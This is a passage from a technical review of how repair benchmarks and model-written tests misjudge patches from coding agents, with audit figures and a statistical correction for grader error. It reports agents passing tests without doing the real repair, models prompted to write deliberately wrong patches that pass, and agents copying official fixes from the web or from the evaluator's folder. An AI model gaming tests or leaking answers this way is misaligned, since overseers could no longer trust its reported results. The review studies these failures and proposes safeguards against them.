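For both models, more patches passed after the loop, and a larger share of the passing patches failed the withheld evaluation. The change looks small because most of the patches had passed before the loop began. Of the 22 passing patches each model gained, 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld evaluation. The first patch had failed on all of these tasks, so they were probably harder than average, and the loop may not have caused the whole difference.

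The loop did repair a few more bugs. Of the 22 Claude patches that newly passed the model-written tests, eight also passed the developers' withheld tests. One of the eight had already passed them before the loop, and two other issues went from resolved to unresolved, so Ahmed and colleagues put the net gain at five, compared with 22 by the model-written tests alone.

In one case, Django's admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The first patch failed a model-written test that used one simple dictionary. The revised patch converted the data to JSON directly and passed, but it displayed the placeholder for an empty value if the conversion failed. The withheld test includes a dictionary that can't be written as JSON and requires Django to display its contents anyway.

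Even when the model couldn't see the test, many of its patches passed the test but failed the withheld evaluation. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 newly passing patches failed that evaluation. When Ahmed and colleagues also removed the extra debugging information, 8 of 14 failed. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 12 of 17 failing in the first setup and 11 of 16 in the second. All of these samples are small.

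Ahmed and colleagues also tried the loop with the developers' own tests for the fix. Of the patches that passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) failed regression tests. These rates exclude patches that overfit the revealed tests without breaking a regression test, because no tests of the fix were withheld to detect them.

Both models are old, and some of the failures in the table may be correct patches, because the withheld tests sometimes reject those. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate faults in the patches from faults in the tests. When a test and the code conflicted, the models rarely changed the test, which is a poor policy if the test is wrong. In 18 of Claude's 22 cases the model edited only the code, and in 3 it edited only the test.

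### How good are model-written tests?

Researchers usually assess a model-written test by running it on the faulty code and on the code with the reference patch applied. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned 1,983 SWE-bench tasks into test-writing tasks this way. A set of tests succeeds if at least one fails before the patch and passes after it, and none fails on the patched code. The best method tested succeeded on 18.5% of issues in a smaller version of the benchmark. Newer tools do much better. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 62.4% success rate for the agent OpenHands with GPT-5-mini on the Verified tasks.

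Mündler and colleagues also used model-written tests as a filter. SWE-agent wrote both patches and tests, and they kept a patch only if all of its tests passed on the patched code. Of the patches they kept, 47.8% resolved the issue, more than double the share without the filter. But the filter kept only 20% of the patches that resolved an issue. SWE-agent resolved 50 of the 276 issues in the smaller benchmark, so at these rates the filter would keep about 21 patches, 10 of them good, and discard 40 good ones. The filter could suit a team that wants to review very few patches, but it would greatly undercount the bugs a tool can fix.

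Being able to fix a bug doesn't imply being able to write a test for it. SWE-agent wrote successful tests for 44 of the 276 issues and resolved 50, but it did both for only 7, when about 8 would be expected if the two abilities were unrelated.

Many tests fail for mundane reasons. Filippelli and colleagues examined 994 tests that two tools wrote with two models, and 435 of them failed. Errors in the test environment caused 120 of the failures, and incorrect use of a library caused 101. The assertion checked the wrong thing in 58 cases, and the model had misunderstood the requirement in only 19. A wrong assertion is harder to notice than a crash and more dangerous, because its failure looks just like a bug in the patch.

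The way a tool writes tests also affects what share of them are sound. AssertFlip first writes a test that passes on the faulty code, then reverses the assertion so that the test fails. With GPT-5-mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's 263 tests were unsound, compared with 39.2% of OpenHands' 464. OpenHands still produced more sound tests in total, 282 to 218.

A test can correctly fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference patch, yet still misjudge other patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents, labelled correct or wrong by running each benchmark's official tests. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the model's tests failed on the faulty code, passed on the reference patch, accepted every correct agent patch and rejected every wrong one.

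| Model | Reproduced the reference change | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All correct on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

The last column is a very strict measure because a single misjudged patch fails the task, and the average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. If tests had a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, they would judge every patch correctly on only 26% of such tasks. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks that were easy for most models. The leading models' scores are too close to rank them.

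The acceptance rates are more worrying for repair. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches on average, so an agent that relied on them would often go on editing code that was already right. One of its tests for the web server Caddy rejected a correct patch because the test required an error when a setting that lists network addresses was empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests require that error. The test also didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. The issue doesn't mention order, so the official tests may be at fault there.

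Learning to write tests may also make a model better at repair. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a model on repair examples and another on both repair and test-writing examples. The second version's average success rate was 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, 8.2 higher on a multilingual version and 4.1 higher on SWE-Bench Pro. But it also had far more training data, and they didn't train a version with the same amount of extra repair examples, so part of the gain may come from the additional training.

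Tests written to catch a particular wrong patch have similar problems. In an audit first released in June 2026, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. The faults Rajan traced included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. The tests covered only 11 tasks, and the model tried again after each failure, so difficult tasks may have raised the rate by adding more failed tests.

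Asking a language model whether such a test works is a poor substitute for running it. In Rajan's audit, a model judged that certain tests would block the wrong patches they targeted. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of these verdicts, and 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference patch, and 16 blocked nothing because they passed on both the reference patch and the wrong one.

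### Passing without doing the task

A model can also satisfy the tests without attempting the real repair. Three programmers inspected the patches and logs from 800 TDFlow runs in which the system could see the developers' tests, and found 7 cases of this (0.9%). Han and colleagues counted all seven as failures. TDFlow had several safeguards against this behavior, so the figure is weak evidence about tools without them.

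The rates for 2026 come from Rajan, who ran test-passing patches and the reference patches to compare them, then used language models to judge whether each difference made the patch wrong. Three of the sets in the table contain attempts collected for training coding models, and DeepSWE is a benchmark.

| Source of the patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
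| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| DeepSWE, five leading models | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |

The first two rows leave out patches identical to the reference patch, which raises their rates slightly. No person checked the labels. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches labeled wrong in the SWE-smith data but called another 32 wrong, so the rate there could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

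These figures include mistakes as well as exploitation. Some of the SWE-smith patches worked only for the values used in the tests. But seven of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces were partial repairs or broke something else, and the other two belonged to tasks whose tests didn't check the issue. A model trained on any of these patches learns from repairs that didn't work. The effect may be small. Rajan cites an experiment on short programs in which weak tests during training changed later performance by 0.20 points.

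Weak tests would accept many more wrong patches than repair tools usually submit. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, it succeeded on 11 of 49 Verified tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both rates treat a patch as wrong if its behaviour differs at all from the reference patch's. They fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs that the issue mentions are counted. On DeepSWE, the tests for 9 of 112 tasks accepted a deliberately wrong patch, but 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches were judged wrong.

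A patch written to cheat may still be correct. Of the 91 passing patches Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the reference patch, 28 matched it. The model may have memorized the reference patch, or the correct fix may have been the simplest way to pass the tests.

### Safeguards

An evaluator should judge the final patch with held-out tests, though the tool can use other tests while it searches for a fix. If the tool's developers run the held-out tests after every change to the tool and keep the changes that raise the score, those tests have become part of the search. Ideally, someone other than the model that wrote the patch should write the held-out tests, so that the model's misunderstandings don't carry over into them.

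The harness should also restore the original test files and test settings after applying the tool's patch and before the final run, so that the patch can't affect them. Editing a test isn't always cheating, since an old test may require the faulty behaviour. Restoring the files lets the evaluator judge only the code, whatever the agent's reasons for editing the tests. TDFlow is stricter and prevents patches from changing the test folders.

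The tool must not have access to the later fix. For an old bug, the fix may be in the project's later history, on the internet, or in a newer release installed on the same machine. Agents asked to repair security flaws have retrieved upstream fixes this way. The evaluator can remove the later history, block the network and, as Han and colleagues did, let the agent see only the project's folder. These measures don't help if the model memorised the fix during training.

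Finally, the evaluator should run the reference patch through the same harness several times to check that a correct solution can pass. Mündler and colleagues excluded 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the reference patch couldn't run without errors or didn't pass its own tests reliably. Some of those tests timed out, and others failed at random. If no correct patch can pass a task's tests, any patch that passes is a false acceptance. Tests can be too strict even when the reference patch passes, so strictness needs a separate review.

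## Is a vulnerability fixed when the exploit stops working?

A report of a security flaw often includes an input that triggers it, which researchers call a proof of concept or an exploit. An evaluator can run the exploit on the patched program and see whether it still works. This check is very easy for C and C++ programs, where many flaws cause a crash. But it only establishes that one input no longer crashes the program, not what the program should do with that input or any other.

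A patch can stop the exploit and still be wrong in two ways. An attacker may be able to reach the same flaw with a different input, or the patch may reject legitimate inputs along with the malicious one. Accepting a bad patch also does more harm for a vulnerability than for an ordinary bug, because the project may tell its users they are safe while attackers keep looking for another way in.

### Two crashes and their patches

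*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, a study from Northwestern University, gives an example from the programming language PHP. PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or strings. PHP has an internal number for each data type, and the faulty code added the two endpoints' type numbers to decide whether both were strings. The call `range(9.9, [])` passes a decimal number and an empty array, and their sum was as high as for two strings, so the code tried to read a string that wasn't there and PHP crashed.

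PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and adds a check just before the code reads the string, raising an error if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to convert the text in `range(9.9, '0')` to a number and return a list of numbers, and the defensive patch raises an error instead. The developers added a test for this call with their fix, and only their patch passes it.

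*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that stops an exploit but leaves the flaw reachable. The compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, should pack a call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. In one kind of assignment, it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs compiled code expected an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. This stopped the exploit, which assigned to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still triggers the flaw. Also, if the first argument is an array, mruby mistakes it for the whole argument list and silently computes the wrong result.

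Agents often patch the place where the program crashed, because the crash report lists the functions that were active at that moment. On SEC-bench, a set of 300 C and C++ repair tasks, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a listed function. In 92 tasks the developers' fix was outside the listed functions, yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed a listed function and stopped the exploit.

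### Crashes stopped and developers' tests passed

The Northwestern researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They kept a bug only if the project's developers had added or revised a test as part of the fix. In the comparison below, the agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the exploit.

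| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Stopped the crash but failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

Judged only by whether the crashes stopped, Opus 4.7 fixed nearly every vulnerability in the benchmark. The existing tests didn't correct that impression, because almost every patch passed them. Some developers' tests may be too narrow, and the study doesn't report a manual review of the patches that failed, so the last column isn't the share of wrong patches.

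The information given to the agent affected how many crashes it stopped more than how many of its fixes passed the developers' tests. With instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 23 of 25 crashes instead of 18, but passed the developers' tests on 9 bugs instead of 7. When it could read the exploits for the Go bugs, which were short Go programs, it stopped 59 of 62 crashes instead of 43, but the number of fixes passing the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The C and C++ exploits were mostly binary files, and access to them changed neither count. Each set-up ran only once, so differences of one or two bugs mean little.

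### Leaked fixes and lost passes

The researchers also describe runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 in which the agent found the official fix or something close to it:

- The agent had web access while repairing the Go package xz. Its first four actions were web requests, and the last of these retrieved the official patch.
- For bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the bug description said that an old issue had returned. The agent searched the project's history for the issue number and found a commit with the same change as the official fix. A human developer would reasonably do the same.
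- In a PHP task, the agent could read the evaluator's own folder, which contained the official patch. It submitted identical code.

The xz and bluemonday patches passed both the exploit check and the developers' tests. Stricter tests don't detect copying, because a copied fix is usually correct.

Other faults lowered the score. In the web framework Fiber, the agent repaired the flaw and then rewrote an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test, so their test patch no longer applied and the harness recorded a failure. Collisions like this affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. In another set-up, Claude Code sent every shell command to a second model for a safety check, but the researchers' server didn't recognise that model, so each command waited about two minutes. This delay mainly hurt results on large projects.

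Such leaks are possible in many existing evaluations. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets the Northwestern study surveyed, six keep the project's full history, and none blocks network access.

A model may also remember a fix from training. Shen, Li and colleagues found that on average 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the relevant code and had no tools. Memorisation may not explain all of this, because an agent that can explore the project is more likely to find an obvious fix.

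### Why Vul4Py reports so few wrong patches

Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much more favourable results for tests in *Vul4Py*. They ran six repair systems on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. The systems produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test, and 104 of those also passed the projects' functional tests. Two authors compared the 104 patches with the developers' fixes and judged 98 correct, a precision of 94%. The other six omitted conditions that the developers' fixes handled and the tests didn't check.

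Most of the difference from the Northwestern results probably comes from what "exploit test" means. In Vul4Py, it means the test that the developers added with their fix. A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed this kind of test. The 94% figure covers only patches that had already passed such a test, so both results could be true of the same tool.

The tests in Vul4Py are also unusually good. Bui and colleagues read each one to confirm that it checked the reported flaw, ran the code that the fix changed, and matched the published description of the vulnerability. The Northwestern researchers required a meaningful test and checked that the official fix passed it, but acknowledge that some tests may be incomplete or too narrow.

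The programming language matters too. Many of the Python flaws involve missing resource limits, access to forbidden files or malicious web content, so a test has to specify how the program should handle bad input. For a C program, the exploit check may require only that the program doesn't crash. The Northwestern results for Sonnet 4.0 fit this explanation. Of the model's patches that stopped the crash, 14 of 23 in C and C++ failed the developers' tests, compared with 17 of 43 in Go and 7 of 21 in Rust.

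The repair systems in Vul4Py had more help as well. They received the files and line numbers of the developers' changes, so they were less likely to patch the wrong place. The agents also had commands for running the benchmark's checks.

Finally, two reviewers made the last judgement on the Python patches, while the Northwestern study relied on tests. The reviewers agreed fairly well before discussion, with a kappa of 0.67. But human review doesn't always produce a high success rate. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) cites an earlier manual audit of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 63 vulnerabilities from a government-backed competition. The agent repaired 33 correctly, and only about 62% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were right.

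The 94% also covers only the patches that passed. The best system in Vul4Py, the agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, correctly repaired 41 of the 100 vulnerabilities.

### Attacking the patched program

A patch that blocks one exploit may not block the next, and an evaluator can look for the next one before an attacker does. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, automate this search with two agents, one that attacks and one that repairs:

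1. The attacking agent receives a description of the flaw and writes an exploit. The system runs it on the original program to confirm that it works.
2. The repairing agent edits the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same weakness that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the repairing agent must block that as well. The search continues for up to four rounds.
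5. The system runs all the collected exploits on the final patch and checks that the program's other functions still work.

The system runs each exploit and records it as working, blocked or inconclusive, rather than leaving either agent to decide whether the attack succeeded. A failed build or a timeout counts as inconclusive, so a patch gets no credit for breaking the test set-up.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. It found 68 bypasses in total, and in four runs it was still finding new ones in the last round. The researchers told the agent to look for a different attack but didn't check automatically that each one was more than a variation, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct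 bypass. Three other models produced rates of 31% to 47%.

They also had people write a separate set of attacks that neither agent saw. The project's official fix blocks some of these attacks but not others. The table shows the average share of the attacks that the final patches blocked, counting any vulnerability without an accepted patch as zero.

| Repair method | Attacks that the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | Attacks that the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) |
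|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with no exploit | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Must block one exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Must also block new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Requiring the fix to block a single exploit made no statistically detectable difference, but searching for further attacks did. The search raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 for a single attempt to $2.09 for the full procedure, and some of the unseen attacks still worked.

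The last column also shows that official fixes can be incomplete. The Java library plexus-utils extracts files from archives, and a file's name in an archive could make the library write it outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with those characters and passes. The developers fixed this in 2025 by also comparing the separator after the folder's name. An evaluator who used the 2016 version as the reference patch could have accepted the same mistake from a repair tool.

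The search can't expose a patch that rejects everything, since such a patch may leave nothing to attack.

### Comparing behaviour on harmless inputs

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, look for damage to legitimate uses. Their method is a form of differential testing in which the original, vulnerable program is the reference. It needs no official fix, so a project could use it on a new vulnerability. The main version works as follows:

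1. A language model compares the original and patched code and suggests harmless inputs that they might handle differently.
2. A second agent turns these suggestions into real inputs, and the system discards any that crash the original program.
3. The system runs both programs on the remaining inputs and records the values they write to variables in the affected function.
4. It ignores differences in memory addresses and in the order of the same writes, and flags the patch if any other difference remains.

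One of their examples comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program converts a name to a number and uses the number as a position in a list, without checking that the list is long enough. The developers fixed this by adding the check. An incorrect patch adds it too, but also reverses the test for a successful conversion, so it rejects every valid name. This patch passes the exploit check and the project's tests, but given any ordinary name, the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't.

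Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 251 incorrect patches and 134 correct ones, all of which stopped the exploit. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking only for crashes or build failures caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing behaviour caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct ones. The comparison caught only 10% of the incorrect patches when the inputs were made by randomly altering the exploit.

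Many of the false alarms came from changes that the developers had intended. Another OpenSC fix, for example, makes the program stop with an error where it used to carry on without crashing. The researchers made the incorrect patches by altering the developers' fixes, for instance by reversing a condition or changing a limit by one, so the 64% may not apply to mistakes by repair agents.

Comparing the patched program with the original can also miss a flaw that both share. In the mruby case, the original program already gives the wrong result without crashing when the first argument is an array, and the agent's patch leaves that result unchanged, so a comparison would find no difference. An attack on the patched program could expose the remaining flaw, which is why the two checks work best together.

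### How far stronger checks agree with experts

AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) is a set of 136 C and C++ bugs found by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, several models produced patches that built and stopped the exploit for about 60% of them. After ten more minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the official fix, only 5% to 11% of the bugs still had a successful patch.

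Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing. They accepted 5 and rejected 39. The comparison with the official fix accepted the same 5, but also 7 of the 39 that the experts had rejected. The models dated from early 2025 and ran in a basic repair program that could change only one function and kept trying until the crash stopped, so their low scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

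More recent agents still write many patches that stop the original exploit but fail stronger checks. Shen, Li and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities, using generated variations of each exploit, harmless inputs and the projects' own tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit on 97.2% of tasks and all the variations on 81.7%, but passed every check on only 59.2%. Averaged over the agents, checking only the original exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary vulnerabilities. They also moved the old flaws into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit.

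Two tools can also do about equally well on automatic checks while experts prefer one tool's patches. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared their own tool, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. The tools' results did not differ significantly on exploits, test suites and fuzzer-made variations. On the 144 vulnerabilities where both tools' patches had passed, experts who didn't know which tool had written which patch preferred Kumushi's on 68 and Codex's on 39, and rated the other 37 equal. A preference doesn't show that the other patch was wrong, but the experts also judged that more of Kumushi's patches fixed the root cause.

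### Six complex vulnerabilities

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the security company 1Password, reports much worse results but covers only six vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch them, and the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to look for the official fix. Of the other 6,080 patches, 26.0% repaired the flaw cleanly and 20.1% repaired it but changed the program's behaviour in some unrelated way. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both.

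The thousands of patches don't make up for testing only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely among them. The researchers chose recent, serious flaws with complex official fixes, and some of their prompts deliberately gave the model wrong information. The clean-fix rate was 31% when the prompt's information had been carefully checked and 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix.

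The grading is another weakness. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had the same two models grade the patches and averaged their verdicts. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), notes that, according to the paper itself, this grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the true share of clean fixes could be lower than 26%, and the other percentages are also unreliable.

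In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program would run as code. Both models in the study often neutralised certain characters in the text. That may stop the known exploit, but the component that runs the code is still there, and another input might reach it. The proper fix replaces that component with a restricted one. According to 1Password, more than a third of the patches that counted as complete repairs had a weakness of this kind.

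## How to report a repair success rate

Evaluators who disagree about what counts as success can still publish results that others can compare, as long as they show how many defects got through each stage and how often the tests were wrong. A procedure for doing so has six steps:

1. Choose the defects before running the tool, and divide every rate by the number attempted. A defect stays in the count even if the tool crashes, runs out of time or produces no patch.
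2. Decide in advance how many attempts the tool gets and how it picks its final patch, then score only that patch.
3. Record what the tool saw while it worked, including tests, error messages and bare pass or fail results.
4. Report how many defects remain after each stage.
5. Have people review a random sample of the patches that passed and another of those that failed, and let them answer "uncertain".
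6. Publish the estimated share of correct repairs with a confidence interval and the cost of the checking.

Wu and colleagues point out that timeouts, harness errors and skipped tests each need their own count, because leaving them out changes which defects the success rate covers.

### Correcting for the tests' mistakes

Suppose a tool attempts 200 defects. Its patch applies for 180 of them and passes all the tests for 120, so the application rate is 90% and the pass rate is 60%. To estimate the share of defects it repaired correctly, an evaluator needs to know how often the tests make each kind of mistake. Let:

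- *q* be the observed pass rate
- *p* be the true share of attempted defects with a correct patch
- *s* be the chance that a correct patch passes
- *f* be the chance that a wrong patch passes

Correct patches contribute *sp* to the pass rate, and wrong ones contribute *f*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *q* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), so:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

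If *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.20, then *p* = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.533, so the tool correctly repaired about 53% of the defects. The table shows the outcomes of the 200 attempts. Its figures don't add up exactly because they are rounded.

| | Passed | Failed or did not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 5 | 107 |
| Wrong | 19 | 75 | 93 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

An attempt without a usable patch counts as wrong here, so *f* has to cover the 20 patches that didn't apply. If the evaluator had measured the 20% on applied patches only, the calculation would start from 120 passes out of 180 and give 112 correct repairs, or 56% of the 200 defects.

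The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a formula to correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies that formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

It is easy to mistake the share of passing patches that are wrong for *f*. In the example, 19 of the 120 passing patches are wrong, which is 16%, but *f* is 20%. Published audits of test-passing patches have results of 1% to 31%, and they mostly report this share, which depends on how good the tool is. With the same *s* and *f*, a weaker tool that repaired only 20% of the defects would have a pass rate of 35%, and 46% of its passing patches would be wrong.

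An evaluator who doesn't know *s* and *f* can at least try several plausible values, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The table shows the results for the same 60% pass rate.

| Chance that a wrong patch passes | Estimated correct rate if 95% of correct patches pass | Estimated correct rate if 80% of correct patches pass |
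|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 73% |
| 20% | 53% | 67% |
| 30% | 46% | 60% |

Tests that reject many correct patches can make a tool look worse than it is, so the corrected rate can be higher than the pass rate.

If a tool passes the tests on 15% of defects and the evaluator assumes an *f* of 20%, the formula gives an impossible rate of −7%. Either the assumed *f* doesn't fit this tool or the pass rate is unusually low by chance. The formula also fails if *s* equals *f*, because the tests then pass correct and wrong patches equally often.

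### How precise is the estimate?

With 200 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% pass rate is 53% to 67%. The interval for the corrected rate of 53% is wider, 44% to 62%, because dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies the chance variation in *q*.

Even that assumes the evaluator knows *s* and *f* exactly. Suppose the evaluator estimated them from 40 correct patches, of which 38 passed, and 40 wrong ones, of which 8 passed. The interval then widens to 41% to 66%, by the formula Edwards and colleagues give for this case.

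A small validation sample can make a corrected rate too imprecise to be useful. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

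These intervals rely on a normal approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that it performs poorly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a bootstrap instead. A program repeatedly resamples both the main results and the validation results with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of those rates gives the interval. If a tool attempted each defect several times, the program should resample whole defects, with all their attempts, because attempts at the same defect tend to succeed or fail together.

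### Reviewing passes and failures

An evaluator who can have the tool's own patches reviewed doesn't need *s* and *f* at all. Suppose reviewers judge 38 of 45 randomly chosen passing patches correct (84.4%), and 3 of 45 randomly chosen failures (6.7%). The evaluator then weights these shares by how common passes and failures are:

*p* = 0.60 × 0.844 + 0.40 × 0.067 = 0.533

This is the same 53%, with an interval of about 45% to 62%.

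Reviewing only the patches that pass the tests underestimates the success rate, even though most of the failures are wrong. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical researchers likewise usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who tested positive. In the example, reviewing only the passes would give 51%, because the five or so correct patches that the tests rejected would count as wrong. The underestimate would be larger with stricter tests.

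Evaluators also tend to blame the tool for failures caused by the grader. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 faults in its own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

The reviewers shouldn't know which tool wrote a patch or whether it passed the tests. Including some of the developers' own fixes among the patches, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), gives a baseline rejection rate.

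A reviewer who suspects that a patch is wrong should look for an input on which it fails. The SWE-Gym audit in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* turned such inputs into new tests. It kept a test only if the reference patch and every other patch it hadn't judged wrong passed. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. But when two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches the audit had judged wrong, without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 wrong and the other 12.

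Reviewers won't be able to decide whether some patches are correct, and the reported result should reflect that. Suppose the reviewers had judged 35 of the 45 passing patches correct and 4 wrong, and couldn't decide about the other 6. Counting the six as wrong gives an overall rate of 49%, and counting them as correct gives 57%. The evaluator should publish both figures, each with its own confidence interval.

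The 90 reviews would take 30 hours at 20 minutes per patch. Wu and colleagues want evaluators to report the time each stage took, the faults it found, and the correct patches it rejected. A team can then judge whether to run a check on every patch or only on risky ones.

### Why one tool's error rates don't fit another

Measuring *s* and *f* once and reusing them would save most of that work, but *f* depends on the wrong patches as well as the tests. If a tool's failures are mostly empty patches, fail-to-pass tests will reject nearly all of them and *f* will be close to zero, but many more will pass the same tests if the failures are near misses. Rates from another benchmark are even less suitable, because the tests and tasks also differ.

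Correcting with borrowed rates can make a comparison less accurate than not correcting at all. Suppose a second tool also repairs 53.3% of the defects, but its wrong patches pass 30% of the time instead of 20%. Its pass rate is 64.7%, so it seems to lead the first tool by 4.7 points. An evaluator who corrects both scores with an *f* of 20% gets 59.6% for the second tool and 53.3% for the first, a lead of 6.2 points, when the true difference is zero. The false lead grows because the correction divides the 4.7-point error by *s* − *f*, which is 0.75.

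The problem can be much larger when the grader is a language model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. The other two graders' acceptance rates ranged more widely, from 7.5% to 95% and from 9.5% to 90%.

The study then compared 20 pairs of agent versions. Estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average when they used the graders' raw verdicts. Correcting the newer version's score with error rates from the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points. In one pair, the versions differed in settings and scaffold (the software that runs the model). This change lowered the test-based success rate by 0.4 points, but the verdicts of two graders showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

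Fiedler found the same weakness in grading exam answers. On biology questions, one grader's *s* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises estimating *s* − *f* separately for each model and being cautious when it is small or differs between them.

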